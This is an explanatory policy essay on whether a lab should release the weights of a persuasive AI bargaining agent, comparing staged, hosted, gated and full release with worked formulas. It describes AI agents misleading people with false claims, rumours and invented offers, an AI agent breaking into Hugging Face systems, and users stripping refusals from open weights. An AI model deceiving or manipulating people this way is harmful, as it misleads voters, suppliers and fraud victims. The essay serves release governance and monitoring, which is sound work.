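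Both sides had money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest AI companies from competition. These interests are a good reason to check each side's arguments, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and weigh proven risks against benefits before restricting any. That standard would nearly always favour releasing a persuasive agent, because harm from persuasion is hard to prove even when it happens. Requiring proof of safety would nearly always forbid release. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor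 David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A lab therefore has to base its release decision on estimates rather than proof.

### Equal access for rivals and weaker bargainers

The best argument for publishing a persuasive system is that somebody will have one anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival that has a stronger case. If both campaigns can download the same agent, neither gains that advantage from its AI. The argument also applies to bargaining, since people in Anthropic's experimental market got worse prices when a weaker model represented them.

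Equal access makes the contest fairer for the two campaigns, but it does not protect the voter. In the most persuasive set-up in the British levers study, a conversation contained six or seven inaccurate claims. A voter who talked to both campaigns' agents could hear roughly 13 such claims.

The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that correcting false claims can work, so a supporter of openness could reply that each side would correct the other's. But this only works if the same person listens to both. Suppose each campaign contacts the same million people, and 2% talk to each agent, independently of whether they talk to the other. 39,200 people would hear from only one agent, and 400 would hear from both. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, because people who chat with one agent are more likely to chat with another, but most of those who talk to an agent would still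 hear only one side.

The argument is stronger for bargaining, because the other party can use an agent too. A tenant's agent can check a landlord's figures and ignore a false deadline. However, people who are allowed to download an agent can't always run it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. A tenants' association would have to rent a large model from a hosting company, and the lab could offer much the same service directly.

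Open weights may still make that service cheaper, since many companies can compete to host them. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long cyber test would cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, but the difference in price is likely to matter to a tenants' association.

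Commey offers a simple way to work out who gains from a release. Some groups would soon find a substitute for the agent anyway, so its release adds little to what they can do. If substitutes turn up at a constant rate λ per year, the ability that a release adds for a group after *t* years is

added ability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the agent is to the group. Suppose a national campaign would take three months on average to find an equally good agent (λ = 4), and a tenants' association would take two years (λ = 0.5). One year after release, access to the agent adds 2% of *q* for the campaign and 61% for the association.

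An amateur fraudster may also need two years to find a substitute, and would then gain the same 61%. Release most benefits people with few alternatives, whatever they want the agent for. A hosted service can at least try to admit the tenants and exclude the fraudster, although it will sometimes reject tenants and admit fraudsters.

### Independent study and counter-messaging

Outsiders can measure how persuasive a model is without its weights, and most of the experiments described earlier used hosted models. Outsiders need the weights to examine a model's internals, test what fine-tuning could do without the developer's permission, or repeat an experiment after a provider has retired the model. Gated access can meet most of these needs, as long as researchers don't fear losing access if they publish unwelcome results.

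Hosted models can also refuse to help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, and the company wanted other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A bank that studies scam conversations could have the same problem, because the text looks similar whether someone is investigating a scam or writing one.

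This is a good argument for giving defenders a model they can run themselves, but it does not require the lab to publish its most persuasive one. A bank can analyse scams with an ordinary open model. When only the restricted model is adequate, Commey suggests a special mode for identified responders, with logging and later review, or a non-public, self-hosted copy.

Persuasive AI has direct benefits besides talking people out of conspiracy theories. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who defended their own view against an AI became less hostile to their opponents (by 0.33 standard deviations) and less polarised in their opinions (by 0.43) than people who wrote an essay without an AI. Charities and health agencies could offer such conversations through a hosted service. Open weights would help most where the conversations are confidential or where no provider supports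 the local language.

The benefit also depends on someone setting up the service and attracting users. A counter-message, unlike a software patch, has to convince each person separately, so wide access to the weights does less to defend people against persuasion than it does to defend software.

### Local control and concentrated power

A hospital that relies on a hosted agent can lose it through no fault of its own. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a 12 June order from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A hospital using either model to negotiate a purchase would have lost its agent partway through, while a model on the hospital's own servers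 would have kept working.

Anthropic objected that similar capabilities were widely available from other models. The Next Web compared this with the open letter published the following month, because both implied that restricting a model mainly takes it away from people who follow the rules. The comparison is fair on availability, but Anthropic hosted its models, so it could still monitor them and close accounts.

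Local control also keeps confidential information, such as the highest price a hospital will pay, away from the lab. This claimed benefit of openness is especially hard for a hosted service to match. A lab could meet part of the demand by giving approved hospitals a copy of the weights under contract, but it would then have to trust each hospital to keep its copy secure.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. If all the strong models were closed, outsiders would have to trust a few companies not to covertly persuade their large audiences.

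However, publishing the bargaining agent would do little about this, because downloading the weights does not give a rival such an audience. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) similarly argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights alone do not ensure democratisation or accountability. The worry about power is a reason to have some strong open models, and several already exist.

A lab that estimates added harm by comparing its model with existing ones should estimate added benefit the same way. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can already argue a tenant's case, the lab cannot count the whole value of giving tenants an advocate as a benefit of its own release. It can count only the improvement, and only until another open model catches up. Making the comparison for harms but not for benefits would bias the lab towards release.

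Hedlin proposes changing labs' incentives rather than relying on their restraint. The American government would promise to pay labs tens of billions of dollars in total for open models that met set standards of performance and safety. If those standards included tests of manipulation, labs would be paid for running the tests as well as for publishing the models. Hedlin's examples of dangerous capabilities are cyber and biological, so the list would need to be expanded to include persuasion.

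### What each form of release prevents and costs

The lab has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Form of release | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Dependence on the lab for access | Monitoring, correction and recall; outsiders can strengthen the agent |
| A smaller or older model | Immediate public access to the best version | Quality for honest users; outsiders can still improve it |
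| Weights without the bargaining training or planner | Ready-made access to the agent's main skill | Much of the reason to download it; a well-funded group can rebuild what is missing |
| Gated research access | Most casual and anonymous misuse | Time spent on vetting, exclusion of unknown applicants, and a risk of leaks |
| Hosted use with monitoring | Unsupervised changes to the agent, and abuse that monitors notice | Users' privacy and independence |
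| Delay | Use of the weights for some months | The same months of benefit |
| No release | All outside use of this agent | All the benefits, and most outside checks on the lab's claims |

Publishing an older model is a sound choice if it persuades and bargains no better than the reference model, and it lets researchers study a model related to the current agent. A smaller model needs more care because it can be strengthened, as the small Llama with a reward model showed, so the lab should also test a strengthened version.

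Withholding one component is harder with a general-purpose agent than it would have been with CICERO, because the agent has no separate planner. The lab would have to separate the agent's abilities during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that divides a model into a large shared core and several small modules. A label on each batch of training data determines which module is active and which weights the training updates. Specialised knowledge can then collect in one module, which the developer can remove before publishing the model.

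The lab could try this with its negotiation transcripts, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated the modular approach only at small scale. Like data filtering, the method would probably be better at isolating hospital price data than at producing a model that cannot argue.

The lab could also let users run part of the model while keeping the rest on its own server, which Casper and colleagues call split deployment. The lab could still withdraw the service, but the two parts must exchange data repeatedly as the model writes, which slows it down. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and researchers do not yet know how much harder this is with a large one.

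If the lab publishes the weights, it should keep the model's refusals and include its filters, even though a determined user can remove them. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who will remove these safeguards, from opportunists, who may not bother. The safeguards also hinder some honest users, so the lab should measure their effects on both misuse and honest use.

Commey used a mathematical model to compare four policies: controlled access (hosted or gated), early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards did best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that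 a policy is best. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, publication with safeguards led controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%.

How the results changed with the assumptions is more useful than the ranking. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was low and in 38.2% when it was high. The share of cases in which publication with safeguards was best rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as defenders gained more from having many participants. Persuasion probably belongs at the end of both ranges that is less favourable to openness, because a fraudster needs little skill to use a fluent agent and a victim gains little from other people having one.

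### What a delay buys

A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defence is ready before an attacker finds a substitute and before the weights come out:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)*T*))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *T* is the length of the delay in years.

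Suppose the planned defence is a public campaign that takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), and attackers find a substitute in three months on average (λ = 4). A one-year delay has an 11% chance of working. Extending the delay indefinitely barely raises that chance, because attackers will usually find a substitute first. Three months is close to the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model in December, although a particular fraudster may take more or less time.

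A defence that platforms can introduce in two months (μ = 6) does much better. A three-month delay then works 55% of the time and a one-year delay 60%, so most of the gain comes in the first three months. The lab should therefore give its early copies to banks, marketplaces and messaging services that can change their systems quickly, and agree with them beforehand on what they will change.

### When a hosted stage is worth its cost

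Staged release has supporters on both sides of the debate. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a developer's case for publishing models, includes it. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing papers first, then offering an API, then releasing the weights and guardrails. A hosted stage lets the lab learn about the model before releasing the weights, which can't be undone, but it also delays the benefits of open release. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the hosted stage is to reveal a problem.

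Suppose publishing the agent's weights would bring 30 units of benefit and has a 10% chance of causing 200 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected net benefit of 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10 units. The lab could instead host the agent for a year first, which would reduce the benefit by 10 units. If the agent is harmful, the lab finds out during that year with probability *d* and does not publish the weights.

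| What is true of the agent | Probability | Publish now | Host first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 30 | 20 |
| Harmful, and the stage reveals it | 0.1 × *d* | −170 | 0 |
| Harmful, and the stage misses it | 0.1 × (1 − *d*) | −170 | −180 |

The value of hosting first is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × (−180) = 18 − 18 + 18*d* = 18*d*

This exceeds 10 only if *d* is greater than 10/18, or about 0.56. A hosted stage that misses a harmful agent half the time is worth 9 units, slightly less than publishing immediately.

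If the stage wrongly flags a harmless agent as harmful with probability *f*, its value falls to 18 × (*d* − *f*), so it must catch more harmful agents to be worthwhile. A stage that catches 70% of harmful agents but also flags 20% of harmless ones is again worth only 9 units, less than the 10 it costs. A shorter stage that cost 5 units and had no false alarms would be worthwhile whenever *d* exceeded about 0.29, though it may also detect less.

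Even if *d* is low, publishing at once may not be the lab's best choice, because the calculation leaves out permanent hosting. Suppose a hosted service would bring 15 units of benefit and negligible harm for as long as it ran. Permanent hosting would then be better than publishing now, which yields 10 units. A hosted stage followed by publication would be better still only if *d* exceeded about 0.77, assuming the lab kept hosting the agent if it found a problem.

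### Why quiet persuasion is easy to miss

Users could see GPT-4o's excessive flattery in their own conversations, but the bargaining agent might do harm that nobody notices. A hospital that leaves a buying group because of a false rumour may never learn where the rumour came from, and a supplier who believes an invented rival offer has no reason to complain.

The worst users may also avoid the hosted stage. If the lab has announced when it will publish the weights, a fraud ring can wait for a copy that nobody monitors. Other harms may appear only after someone fine-tunes the agent, or may take longer to build up than the hosted stage lasts.

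Three things must happen for the lab to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that serious misusers appear during the hosted stage, a 60% chance that their misuse leaves a trace, and an 80% chance that the lab interprets the trace correctly. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the hosted stage is worth only 4.3 units. An uneventful year would reduce the estimated chance that the agent is harmful from 10% to 7.8%.

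The lab can raise *d* by looking for harm instead of waiting for reports. It could pay a team to act as a fraud ring, with consenting participants as targets. It could let the team fine-tune the hosted agent freely, since Casper and colleagues note that a developer using such access as a step towards release will usually want to see realistic misuse, not block it. It could also contact suppliers some weeks after a negotiation and ask whether what the agent told them was true.

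If this work had an independent 50% chance of exposing a harmful agent, *d* would rise from 0.24 to 1 − 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62. The hosted stage would then be worth 11.2 units, so it would be better than immediate publication if the extra work reduced that value by less than about 1.2 units.

The lab can check its monitors by staging 100 manipulative negotiations among the real ones and counting how many the monitors flag. If they flag 30, they probably catch between 21% and 39% of similar cases. The people who review the alerts should not know which cases are staged.

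### What to do after release

During a hosted stage, the lab should watch for groups of accounts that tell the same story, agents that break promises, and suppliers who dispute what an agent told them. It should also record how many negotiations it has examined and in which languages, because a lack of complaints from Polish suppliers means little if the agent has hardly negotiated in Polish.

Once the weights are public, the lab has to rely on indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at abuse of comparable hosted models and modified versions that people post publicly. The lab could search Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, for versions that advertise fewer refusals or better sales results. It can put an identifying mark in the weights, or test statistically whether another model descends from its own. People can defeat both methods with some effort, and those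 who upload modified copies often leave out the licence's restrictions.

The lab should decide whom to tell before it has anything to report:

- Banks and fraud investigators need to know about a new kind of scam.
- Election officials and messaging platforms need to know about covert campaigning.
- The sites that distribute or run the model need to know about dangerous versions.
- Other labs and regulators need to know if the weakness is likely to affect other models.
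- People whom the agent misled during a hosted stage need a correction.

A warning should describe the tactic and how to recognise it, without the prompts or training data that would help someone copy it.

The lab should also write down the conditions for stopping the next stage before it begins. The lab could stop if investigators confirm a serious fraud, if the strengthened agent crosses a red line in a new test, if monitors miss more than an agreed share of staged cases, or if the promised defences are not ready. It should also stop if too few people have used the agent for the lab to have learned anything from the stage. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes, so a good result for the hosted agent does not automatically justify releasing its weights.

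The lab still has some influence after the weights have spread. It can ask distribution sites to remove the files, which makes them harder to find but doesn't eliminate existing copies. If the agent is too large for most people to run, the lab can ask hosting companies to check customers' identities and watch for abuse. It can also publish samples of the agent's output, help the people it is being used against, and withhold the reward model, the conversation data and the next version. These measures will do little about a small model that runs on a laptop, which is another reason to test small models as carefully as large ones.

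### Common errors and their signs

Commey recommends that a lab write a memo for each release that names the groups affected, estimates their access with and without the release, gives the evidence, and lists what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a sharp fall in running costs. Someone who did not work on the release can check the memo for the following errors.

| Error | Sign of it in the memo |
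|---|---|
| Treating a lack of reported harm as proof of safety | It reports no incidents but does not estimate the chance of noticing one |
| Leaving the attacker vague | It refers to "malicious actors" without describing their skills, money or time, a gap that Zhang finds throughout the field |
| Delaying without a purpose | It sets a date for the next stage but names nobody who will build a defence by then |
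| Making staging a formality | No result would stop the release, or the company has already promised customers the weights |
| Counting equal access as protection | It lists benefits for campaigns and companies but none for the people they will persuade |
| Counting benefits in full and harms only at the margin | It subtracts what existing models can do from one side only |
| Considering only two choices | It has no estimate for permanent hosting or for an older model |
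| Mistaking the lab's interest for the public's | It adds revenue to the public benefits, or leaves revenue out although it influenced the choice |

The last error can push a lab toward either withholding or publishing the weights. A company that sells hosted access profits from keeping them private, whether or not that protects anyone, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard profits from publishing them, even though misuse would harm other people. Recording the expected revenue from each option separately lets a reviewer see whether the company prefers the option that would earn it the most.
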